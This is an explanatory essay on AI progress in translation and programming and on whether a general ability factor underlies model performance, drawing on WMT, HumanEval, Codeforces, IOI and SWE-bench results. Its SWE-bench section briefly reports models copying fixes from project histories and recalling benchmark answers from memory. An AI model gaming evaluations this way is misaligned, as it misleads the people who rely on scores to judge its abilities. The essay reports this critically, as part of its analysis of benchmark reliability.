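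In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) measured how much bilingual text was in the 780 billion tokens of training data for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. They divided the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and used a program to label the language of every token. A passage counted as bilingual if it contained a run of English and a run of another language. For the 44 other languages they studied, 1.4% of all passages were bilingual.

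The researchers read 100 of these passages that mixed English and French, and only 20 contained translated text. Another 20 had related content in the two languages, such as a paraphrase. In 24, unrelated French and English text happened to be on the same page. The others mostly cited French names and titles or came from conversations that switched between languages.

Briakou and colleagues counted the translations using a program that represents the meaning of a sentence in any language as a list of numbers. They paired sentences whose numbers were close and found over 30 million pairs, in 0.34% of all passages. Every language had at least thousands of pairs, and the most common languages had more than a million each. The true total is higher, because the search covered only pairs of whole sentences in which one was in English.

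These accidental translations were good enough to train a conventional translation system. A system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

The pairs also showed how people label translations on the web. Researchers usually prompt a model with the English name of the target language ("French:"), but many web pages use the language's own name ("Français:"). When PaLM translated out of English with no worked examples in the prompt, it wrote in the right language 69% of the time with the English name and 97% with the native name. Its average score on chrF, which is like BLEU but compares sequences of characters, rose from 31 to 45. With five worked examples, it scored about 50 with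 either name. Much of PaLM's apparent weakness in less common languages was therefore a failure to identify the task from the prompt.

### Removing the translations

Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on samples of the same data. They removed the passages with translations, then all bilingual passages, then all text in other languages, each time adding other text to keep the total the same. These are the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no worked examples:

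| Training text | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training text, but removing them lowered the smaller model's score by 59% and the larger model's by 7.5%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the drops were 40% and 10%, respectively.

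The larger model could translate into English after training on English alone, though only from languages that use the Latin alphabet. The program that labelled languages made mistakes, so the training data probably still contained some foreign text, and a larger model may learn more from it. Writing in another language was much harder to learn from English-only training. With five worked examples, the larger model's chrF score for translating from English into the same four languages was 47.7 after training on everything, 44.7 after training without translations and 25.8 after training on English only.

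It's misleading to say that PaLM learned to translate without translation data. Nobody deliberately gave it a translation dataset, but its training text contained millions of translations, including some for each of the 44 languages. In the terms used earlier for exams, PaLM had plenty of task familiarity. It's more defensible to say that a large enough model doesn't need many translations, because it can learn most of the skill from ordinary text in each language. The results for the 8-billion-weight model support this, at least for common European languages. But nobody trained the full-size PaLM without the translations, and results from two model sizes are weak evidence about a model nearly 70 times larger.

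Languages with more ordinary text in PaLM's data also had more translations (a correlation of 0.94). A language that is rare on the web therefore has little of either, which should widen the gap in translation quality between common and rare languages more than a shortage of translations alone would.

### General models against human translators

WMT is the best record of how general models compare with dedicated systems and human translators. Its organisers collect recent texts, pay agencies to translate them, and have professional raters score the human and machine translations. For most languages, the raters mark each error, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. The subtitle of the organisers' 2023 report was "LLMs are here but not quite there yet".

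By 2024 general models were ahead of most dedicated systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best or statistically tied for best in nine of 11 language pairs. Unbabel's Tower-70B, a language model adapted for translation, did the same in eight. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was best or statistically tied for best in 14 of 16 pairs, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

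Automatic scores ranked the systems differently. Tower-70B came first in every language pair in 2024, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, another specialised model, came first in nearly every pair in 2025. Both systems had used automatic measures of quality to train the model or choose its translations, so they were in effect optimised for this kind of scoring.

The human translations were in the top group for eight of 11 language pairs in 2024 but only six of 15 in 2025. The languages changed between the two years, however, so it's fairer to look at pairs that were in both. Here are seven of them, with the score of the best general model in each year:

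| Translation | Best general model, 2024 | Human, 2024 | Best general model, 2025 | Human, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 88.2 | 89.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Chinese | 89.6 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| English to Czech | 91.2 | 92.9 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.5 | 87.3 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 93.0 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 90.1 |
| English to Japanese | 91.0 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
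| English to Icelandic | 81.9 | 93.1 | 77.6 | 87.5 |

The organisers chose harder texts in 2025, so only the gap between model and human is comparable across years. In Russian and Czech, general models went from slightly behind the human translation to clearly ahead. In Japanese they fell further behind, and in Icelandic they hardly caught up. The eighth pair, Japanese to Chinese, went from a tie to a human lead.

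I wouldn't put much weight on any single row. A different agency may translate each language, and some do better work than others. In 2024 an automatic check gave the Hindi translations a low score. The agency replied that they were flawless, but the raters later ranked them below six of the machine systems. The Russian translation's score of 70.5 in 2025 may also reflect the quality of that translation more than Gemini's. The ratings are another source of error. In 2025 one person rated all the English-to-Czech translations, and agreement between the raters for Chinese and Japanese was low. But these problems are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. In several widely used languages, the best general models now do at least as well as an ordinary commissioned translation.

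That is still some way below the top of the human range. The 2025 organisers point out that the agencies' translations don't necessarily get as much editing as a published novel or a sworn legal translation. Literary texts received the highest scores, perhaps because raters looking for errors can fail to notice that a correct translation has lost the author's voice.

### Common and rare languages

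GPT-4 was an early sign of how well general models could work in languages other than English. In 2023 OpenAI used a separate program to translate the MMLU exam questions into 26 languages. GPT-4, which scored 85.5% in English, beat GPT-3.5's English score of 70.1% in every language except Marathi (66.7%) and Telugu (62.0%). It scored 77.5% in Welsh, although Telugu has around a hundred times as many speakers, so the number of speakers is a poor guide to how well a model performs in a language.

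These scores show that GPT-4 could understand questions in many languages, but not that it could write well in them, because it only had to choose one of four letters, not write grammatical sentences. Errors in the translated questions may also have lowered the scores in some languages.

WMT tests writing directly, and in 2025 its results varied much more. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with a popular online translation service, which the organisers list only as ONLINE-B, and with the human translation:

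| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ONLINE-B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 67.2 | 92.6 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 94.2 | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 60.2 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 51.8 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 1.7 | 78.5 |
| Maasai | 9.8 | not rated | 9.6 |

Apart from Egyptian Arabic, Gemini's lead over the online service is largest in languages with relatively little text, where a general model should benefit most from what it has learned in other languages. Bhojpuri, for example, is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script. NLLB, which Meta built specifically to translate 200 languages, scored 75.6 in Bhojpuri and only 24.1 in Icelandic, but it was designed for single sentences and WMT used longer passages.

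A small share of the training data usually means lower skill, but it doesn't explain every result here. Gemini did better than the human translation in Bhojpuri and worse in Japanese, which has far more text. In Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the dialect the task called for. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, close to the human translation, so general models could translate into the dialect. Gemini's low score there may have more to do with which variety it wrote in than with its skill in the dialect.

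Gemini also scored higher than the human translator in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. But Kocmi and colleagues describe the machine translations as largely unusable, and models often wrote Swahili instead. The professional translation scored 9.6 out of 100, which suggests that something went wrong with the translation or the rating, and the four raters hardly agreed with each other. AI translation into Maasai isn't close to being useful, but we can't say how far it is from human level.

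*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, which tested models in 30 languages, also found substantial variation between languages on tasks beyond translation, such as summarising and linguistic puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now more than a year old, and newer models have probably narrowed some of these gaps. The 2026 competition should give a better idea of how much, since its new languages include Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). It may be less useful for judging human parity, because any reference translations will be machine output that people have edited or that a program has selected and checked (WMT, 2026), so there may be no translation written by a person from scratch to compare with.

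### One crossing or many

General models reached the level of professional translators in some languages before others, which suggests that translation is not a single skill. A dedicated system had plausibly reached that level from English to German by 2019. General models were at or above the level of the commissioned translations in Ukrainian and Chinese by 2024, and in Czech, Russian, Serbian and Bhojpuri by 2025. They were still clearly behind in Icelandic and Estonian. The exact dates are uncertain, because WMT doesn't test every language each year and the quality of the human translations varies, but no plausible correction would close the gap between German and Icelandic.

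Models reached human-level translation separately for each language, and sometimes for each direction, since they learn to read a language before they can write it well. But one pretraining run improves dozens of languages, and the experiments on PaLM suggest that larger models need fewer translations to link them. This probably explains why translation reached human level in so many languages within a couple of years. Dedicated systems, by contrast, needed a large set of matched sentences for each language pair.

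Progress therefore looks more or less simultaneous depending on how finely we divide the domains. If we count translation as one domain and test it in French or German, we will conclude that AI reached human level in translation at about the same time as in law. But AI had not reached human level in Icelandic translation by the end of 2025.

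## Programming and the limits of pretraining alone

GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, although OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it to. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, to measure this skill. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and its code has to pass about eight automatic tests. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, a site where programmers share code, already contained solutions to many existing ones.

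### Codex and the code in the training text

GPT-3 models with up to 12 billion weights solved almost none of the programming problems in HumanEval. Chen and colleagues trained them for another 100 billion tokens on Python files from GitHub and called the result Codex. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems, and 37.7% after further training on correct standalone functions.

General models could learn some programming too. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, solved 11.6% of the problems. About 8% of its training text was code from GitHub, while none of GPT-3's five training sources was a collection of code. But specialising in code was far more efficient, since a Codex model a twentieth of GPT-J's size solved 13.2%.

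General pretraining contributed surprisingly little to Codex. Models that started from GPT-3 learned faster than models that started from random weights but ended up no better, perhaps because there was so much code to learn from. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) reports a more favourable result from Code Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained further on code. Code Llama's developers found that starting from Llama 2 worked better than training the same design only on code with the same budget. The two findings are compatible, because faster learning helps when the budget is limited.

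Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had taken one introductory programming course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex, though they didn't test any students. If they were right, Codex was near the bottom of the human range, despite having trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code.

### Why GPT-4 looked both good and bad at programming

By 2023 general models had overtaken Codex on HumanEval without a separate stage of training on code that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval, on practice problems from the job-interview site LeetCode, and on contests from Codeforces:

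| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th percentile) | 392 (below 5th percentile) |

GPT-4's HumanEval score is from the base model, so this programming skill did come from pretraining. GPT-4 seemed fairly competent at programming on HumanEval, but on Codeforces it seemed hardly able to program at all.

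Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, point out that writing a short function often only requires translating the description into code. The description of a contest problem doesn't tell the programmer how to solve it. One Codeforces problem gives two strings of letters and asks whether someone could produce the second by typing the first and pressing backspace instead of typing some of the letters. The strings can have 100,000 letters, so trying every combination would take far too long. The contestant has to think of an efficient method, such as comparing the strings backwards from their last letters.

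Contest solutions also tend to be longer, so there are more chances to make a mistake. When Chen and colleagues gave Codex descriptions that chained together simple operations, such as converting text to lower case, each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. If one model gets each step of a program right 80% of the time and a better model gets it right 90% of the time, the success rate on a three-step function rises from 51% to 73%. On a 20-step program, it rises from 1% to 12%, so the better model still fails most of the long problems.

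The scoring also hides some of the progress. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, so GPT-3.5, rated 260, had about a 0.4% chance of placing above a contestant rated 1200, and GPT-4, rated 392, had about a 0.9% chance. That is more than double, but both models were still rated below nearly everyone who enters these contests.

HumanEval has the opposite problem, because incorrect programs can pass its tests. Li and colleagues checked solutions to 50 HumanEval problems that one of their own models had apparently solved, and about 30% of the solutions were wrong. The model had made 200 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong solutions more chances to pass, so the error rate was probably lower for GPT-4, which made only one attempt at each.

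### AlphaCode, a system built for contests

A year before GPT-4, DeepMind's specialised system AlphaCode had done much better on Codeforces. DeepMind built it by pretraining models with up to 41 billion weights on 715 gigabytes of code, then fine-tuning them on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs. It discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests in the problem description, then ran the rest on extra inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It submitted at most ten programs. The first came from the largest group, because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways.

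In ten contests from December 2021, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1238, above 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. That is far higher than GPT-4's 392, but much of the difference may come from the number of attempts. On the team's own set of problems, AlphaCode's largest model solved 31.8% when it chose its ten submissions from a million programs, and 16.9% when it chose from a thousand.

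A fairer comparison with the general models of the time uses APPS, a set of coding problems at three levels of difficulty. Each model below made five submissions, chosen from a thousand programs:

| APPS level | Codex, 12 billion weights | AlphaCode, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 24.5% | 14.4% |
| Interview | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Competition | 3.1% | 4.6% |

Unlike Codex, the AlphaCode model had trained on practice problems from APPS. It beat Codex, which was 12 times its size, on the harder problems but not on the easy ones. Codex was specialised in code, so an ordinary general model would presumably have done worse than either.

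Even so, AlphaCode depended heavily on pretraining. Li and colleagues compared four versions of the 1-billion-weight model with different pretraining. They fine-tuned all four on contest problems, but the version pretrained on Python code learned from and wrote only Python solutions:

| Pretraining | Problems solved, from 1,000 programs | From 100,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 10.5% |
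| Python code | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| Mostly ordinary text | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| Code in many languages | 12.4% | 21.5% |

When models were allowed enough attempts, pretraining on mostly ordinary text, which included some code from GitHub, was about as useful as pretraining on code. But pretrained models solved very few contest problems unless they were also trained on such problems.

Part of the trouble is that lowering the pretraining loss is a different goal from solving problems. A contest problem can have hundreds of correct solutions, and to lower its loss a model has to give some probability to every solution in the training data, even though it needs only one that works. Li and colleagues found that loss was a poor guide to how many problems a model would solve. They changed the fine-tuning objective so that the model could concentrate on solutions to which it already gave high probability,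 and this raised the share of problems it solved.

### o1, o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether this sort of engineering is necessary. It compares o1 and o3, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, with o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

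To make o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, taught the model the contest's answer format, and designed a selection procedure similar to AlphaCode's. IOI problems are split into separately scored subtasks, so o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then wrote its own test inputs, grouped programs with matching outputs, and ranked the groups using test results and a learned scoring function. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

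On recent Codeforces contests, the models did as follows:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training to reason | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
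| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Extra training on programming added 134 points to o1's rating, and the selection procedure added another 407. But o3, which didn't use the procedure, scored 510 points higher than the best version of o1-ioi.

The IOI results show the same pattern. At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Random selection from its programs would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so it had often written good programs but failed to select them. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, which were newer than its training data, and it scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, OpenAI generated 1,024 programs and simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate.

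o3 had apparently learned some of the engineers' tricks for itself. On problems where it was hard to tell whether an answer was right, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the outputs of the two programs.

o3's Codeforces rating still involved some outside help. According to the paper's appendix, a learned scoring function ranked 1,162 programs per problem and chose up to ten to submit. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the ranking put a correct program first. If o3 had generated only one program per problem, its rating would therefore have been lower.

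The comparison is good evidence that elaborate procedures for choosing answers became unnecessary, at least for this model and this kind of contest, but it is no evidence that training on programming did. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of o3's reinforcement learning involved programming problems, but it did use a set of Codeforces problems to monitor o3's progress during training.

### The contests of 2025 and 2026

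In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the contest. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest took nine. The method still involved writing many programs and selecting among them, but a general model now did the selecting.

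The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems, including one that no human team solved. The models had the same five hours as the teams, and official judges marked their answers. However, VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* notes that they technically didn't compete alongside the human teams.

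Specialisation still improves performance. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes versions of Nvidia's Nemotron models trained on 22,000 selected contest problems. This training raised the smaller model, which has 30 billion weights, from 130 points to 291 on the 2025 IOI problems. It reached 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438, with a procedure that repeatedly writes, tests and corrects programs. A larger system, built specifically for the contest, scored 535 out of 600 on the 2026 problems under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. The best human scored 498.

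To Ginsburg's knowledge, no AI system had previously beaten the top human contestant on an IOI problem set. A general model might have done as well on the same problems, so the result doesn't prove that specialised systems are ahead again. But more than half of the smaller model's improvement came from the procedure for testing and correcting its programs, much as selection had mattered more than extra training for o1-ioi.

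### Real software tasks

Contest problems are self-contained, while most programmers spend their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench tests this with bugs and feature requests from real open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its changes have to pass tests that it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had experts select 500 of the tasks to make SWE-bench Verified. On this set, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 without a special procedure for selecting answers, so its improvement wasn't confined to contests.

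OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full set. If all of them were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

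The answers had also appeared in some models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain tasks or their fixes from memory, and Gemini could do so given only a task's ID.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and an audit led by AI agents found 200. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had separately estimated that 15–24% were unsolvable.

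The top score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but by the human count only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed more than 100 broken tasks even if it solved every sound one. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

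Models almost certainly improved at real software work over this period, since flaws that were there from the start can't easily explain a rise of 57 points. But we can't tell from either test how much they improved or how they now compare with professional programmers.

### How much of the effort was specific to programming

Whether AI learned to program "without domain-specific effort" depends on what counts as effort. If it means building a separate system for each contest, the claim is well supported. AlphaCode, a specialised system, reached a rating of about 1240 in early 2022, and the first general model in OpenAI's comparison to match it was o1-preview, two and a half years later. OpenAI published a higher score for o3, a general model, about five months after the specialised o1-ioi entered the 2024 IOI. Specialised systems' lead had shrunk a lot, although two cases are too few to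 establish a trend, and AlphaCode and o1-preview took different tests.

The claim is wrong if effort includes choosing what a model learns from. Developers deliberately added code to pretraining, as Meta did for Llama 3, and then trained reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers. Coding is also where general pretraining by itself fell furthest short. It enabled GPT-4 to write 67% of short test functions correctly, but GPT-4o, which also had ordinary post-training, still ranked below about nine in ten Codeforces contestants. The general models that outperformed the median contestant had all learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

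Programming suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can run a program and check the answer within seconds. Nobody can check a legal memo or a translated novel that way, so how quickly models rose from the 11th to the 99th percentile on Codeforces is probably a poor guide to how fast they will improve at law or literary translation.

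## Whether progress across domains reflects one shared factor

A language model that does better than another at law usually does better at biology and programming too. Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by proposing a single general intelligence, known as g. Researchers have recently applied statistics like Spearman's to language models, and most have found a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. But separate skills can also produce a general factor, so finding one doesn't show that the tests draw on shared skills.

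### How principal component analysis works

Many of these studies use principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is an invented table for five models, with two more columns calculated from their scores:

| Model | Law | Biology | Average | Law minus biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 45 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 45 | +10 |
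| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 75 | −10 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 75 | +10 |

The average of a model's scores in two subjects separates weak models from strong ones, and the difference between the scores shows which subject the model is better at. Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation between models lies in each of these directions.

The method first rescales each benchmark to have a variance of 1, so the total variance of the two benchmarks here is 2. The law and biology scores have a correlation of 0.8, so their correlation matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1), the direction in which both scores rise, gives (1.8, 1.8). Multiplying it by (1, −1), the direction in which one rises and the other falls, gives (0.2, −0.2). The multipliers 1.8 and 0.2 are the eigenvalues, and each equals the variance in its direction. The first component,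 which is the direction (1, 1), therefore accounts for 1.8/2, or 90%, of the variance.

If K benchmarks all have the same non-negative correlation r with one another, the first principal component's share of the variance is r + (1 − r)/K. With r = 0.8 and ten benchmarks, the share is 82%. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, it is 50% with two benchmarks and 10% with ten, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many benchmarks were included.

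Factor analysis is a related method for explaining only the variation that benchmarks share. It sets aside variation specific to one benchmark, such as the effect of an odd answer format.

### One factor or three

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). With so few language models, their statistical model fitted the data poorly. The three factors also correlated with one another, so a weaker general factor could underlie them.

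Post-training may explain part of the result. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), and a single dimension can't describe a change that helps one skill and hurts another. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided this complication by using only base models. The first component was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the next two put more weight on mathematics and programming, and the three together explained about 97% of the variance. The paper used these components to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

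Later studies mostly support a single factor. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one in 591 models, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found one in results published by Artificial Analysis (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026). Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues looked for one in creative work, using 67 datasets in fields such as storytelling, humour and scientific ideas (*AGC-Bench*, 2026).

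| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors, together 82% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | First component, nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | One factor, about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor, 75% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 creative domains | One factor, 81.5% |

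These percentages aren't directly comparable. Beaty and colleagues averaged many datasets within each domain, which removes noise and so raises the correlations between domains. The choice of statistic also seems to matter. For eight tests in Danish, *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reports 75% for the first principal component but 95% for a single underlying factor.

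In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Language models therefore look more one-dimensional than people, but the samples are very different. Suppose a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and running. The older children would do better at all three, so a large general factor would appear, even though running doesn't teach arithmetic. A sample that mixes small models from 2022 with large models from 2025 has the same problem.

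### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer asked whether the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half of the cells in his table were empty. He then divided the models into periods and analysed four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component |
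|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, developers in 2023 and early 2024 all trained larger models on more data, so models improved at everything together. Developers then began to specialise, and the last period begins with OpenAI's o1 and other models trained to reason at length.

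The fall from 92% to 64% is only suggestive, because it compares eight models with four. Krakauer checked his results against chance by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. Even with seven models, about one shuffle in 20 gave a first component of 64% or more. With four models, this would happen much more often. Krakauer acknowledges that he couldn't apply the test to such a small group.

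The first component's share of the variance can also fall when models score near the top of the benchmarks. Suppose four benchmarks measure the same ability, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If ability varies among models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the benchmarks correlate at 100/(100 + 9), or 0.92, and the first component holds 94% of the variance. If all the models are near the top of the scale and the standard deviation of ability is only 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the first component's share to 63%. These numbers look much like Krakauer's, even though the benchmarks still measure a single ability.

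Krakauer's comparison of the two middle periods is somewhat better. With GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) as a fifth benchmark and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% to 77%. Both figures are well above what shuffled scores produce, so a general factor was still present in the later period. When Krakauer instead pooled all the models released up to each date, the first component's share on the original four benchmarks never fell below 90%. The 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 models is further evidence that the factor hasn't collapsed, although their sample also mixes models of different strengths.

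Krakauer also argues that specialised skills trade off against each other beneath the general factor. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing that component would produce almost exactly this average even if there were no trade-offs. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's adjusted scores then add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation between the five benchmarks about −0.25 if their scores vary equally. A model that is better at mathematics than at its other subjects must be worse than its own average at something else, even if learning mathematics didn't weaken any other skill.

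The individual correlations are more informative than their average. MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated, as did GSM8K and HumanEval. This may indicate two narrower groups of skills, one for difficult reasoning and one for carrying out familiar procedures.

### How separate skills produce a general factor

A general factor could appear even if every skill were separate, because later models are better at everything. Suppose release date explains 80% of the variance in each of the law and biology scores, and the remaining variance is uncorrelated between them. The two scores would have a correlation of 0.8, and the first component would explain 90% of the variance, as in the invented table. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero and the first component would explain only 50%, the minimum for two benchmarks.

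Krakauer tested whether release date explains the shared factor by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. In the 19 models with all five scores, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%. Shuffled scores for 19 models would rarely have given more than about 41%, so release date explains only part of the factor. But developers often release small and large models at the same time, and removing the trend over time does not remove these differences in size.

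Model size and the amount of training data could produce a general factor even without transfer between subjects. In the quantization model, a larger model learns more of the separate skills behind each subject. If every model learns equal numbers of skills in law, biology and coding, and scores rise in proportion to the number of skills, the subjects are perfectly correlated and the first principal component explains 100% of the variance. Godfrey Thomson made a related objection to Spearman in 1916, arguing that mental tests might correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities.

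This explanation works because developers train on similar texts, so their models learn the subjects in similar proportions. If half the developers trained mainly on law and the others mainly on code, the correlation between legal and coding skill could disappear or become negative, even though the models still learned in the same way. The size of the general factor therefore depends partly on how similar developers' training texts are.

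The size of the general factor also depends on which tests researchers choose. A researcher who adds a second and third mathematics test to a varied set will usually find a larger general factor, because the three tests overlap. Most popular benchmarks consist of written questions with easily checked answers, and practice with a format such as multiple choice can raise scores on several of them at once. Haznitrama and colleagues found that all ten benchmarks in their analysis had loadings (correlations with the general factor) above 0.76, and they took this as a sign that many benchmarks measure much the same thing.

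The creativity results make it less likely that similarity between the tests is the whole explanation. Writing a joke has little in common with answering a chemistry question, and Beaty and colleagues found that creativity correlated only moderately with general knowledge (0.62) and with a test of reasoning about unfamiliar alphabets (0.55). Yet storytelling, humour, problem solving and the other creative domains formed a single factor, even when the analysis included only datasets scored by a formula instead of by another language model. The models differed in date and size, however, so these results don't rule out the other explanations.

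### What remains after controlling for size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate ability from model size. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A "reasoning" factor has poor construct validity if it mainly measures how many weights a model has.

Kearns analysed 4,395 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. These include detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them, and working out dates. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and it rose with model size. But when Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the general factor.

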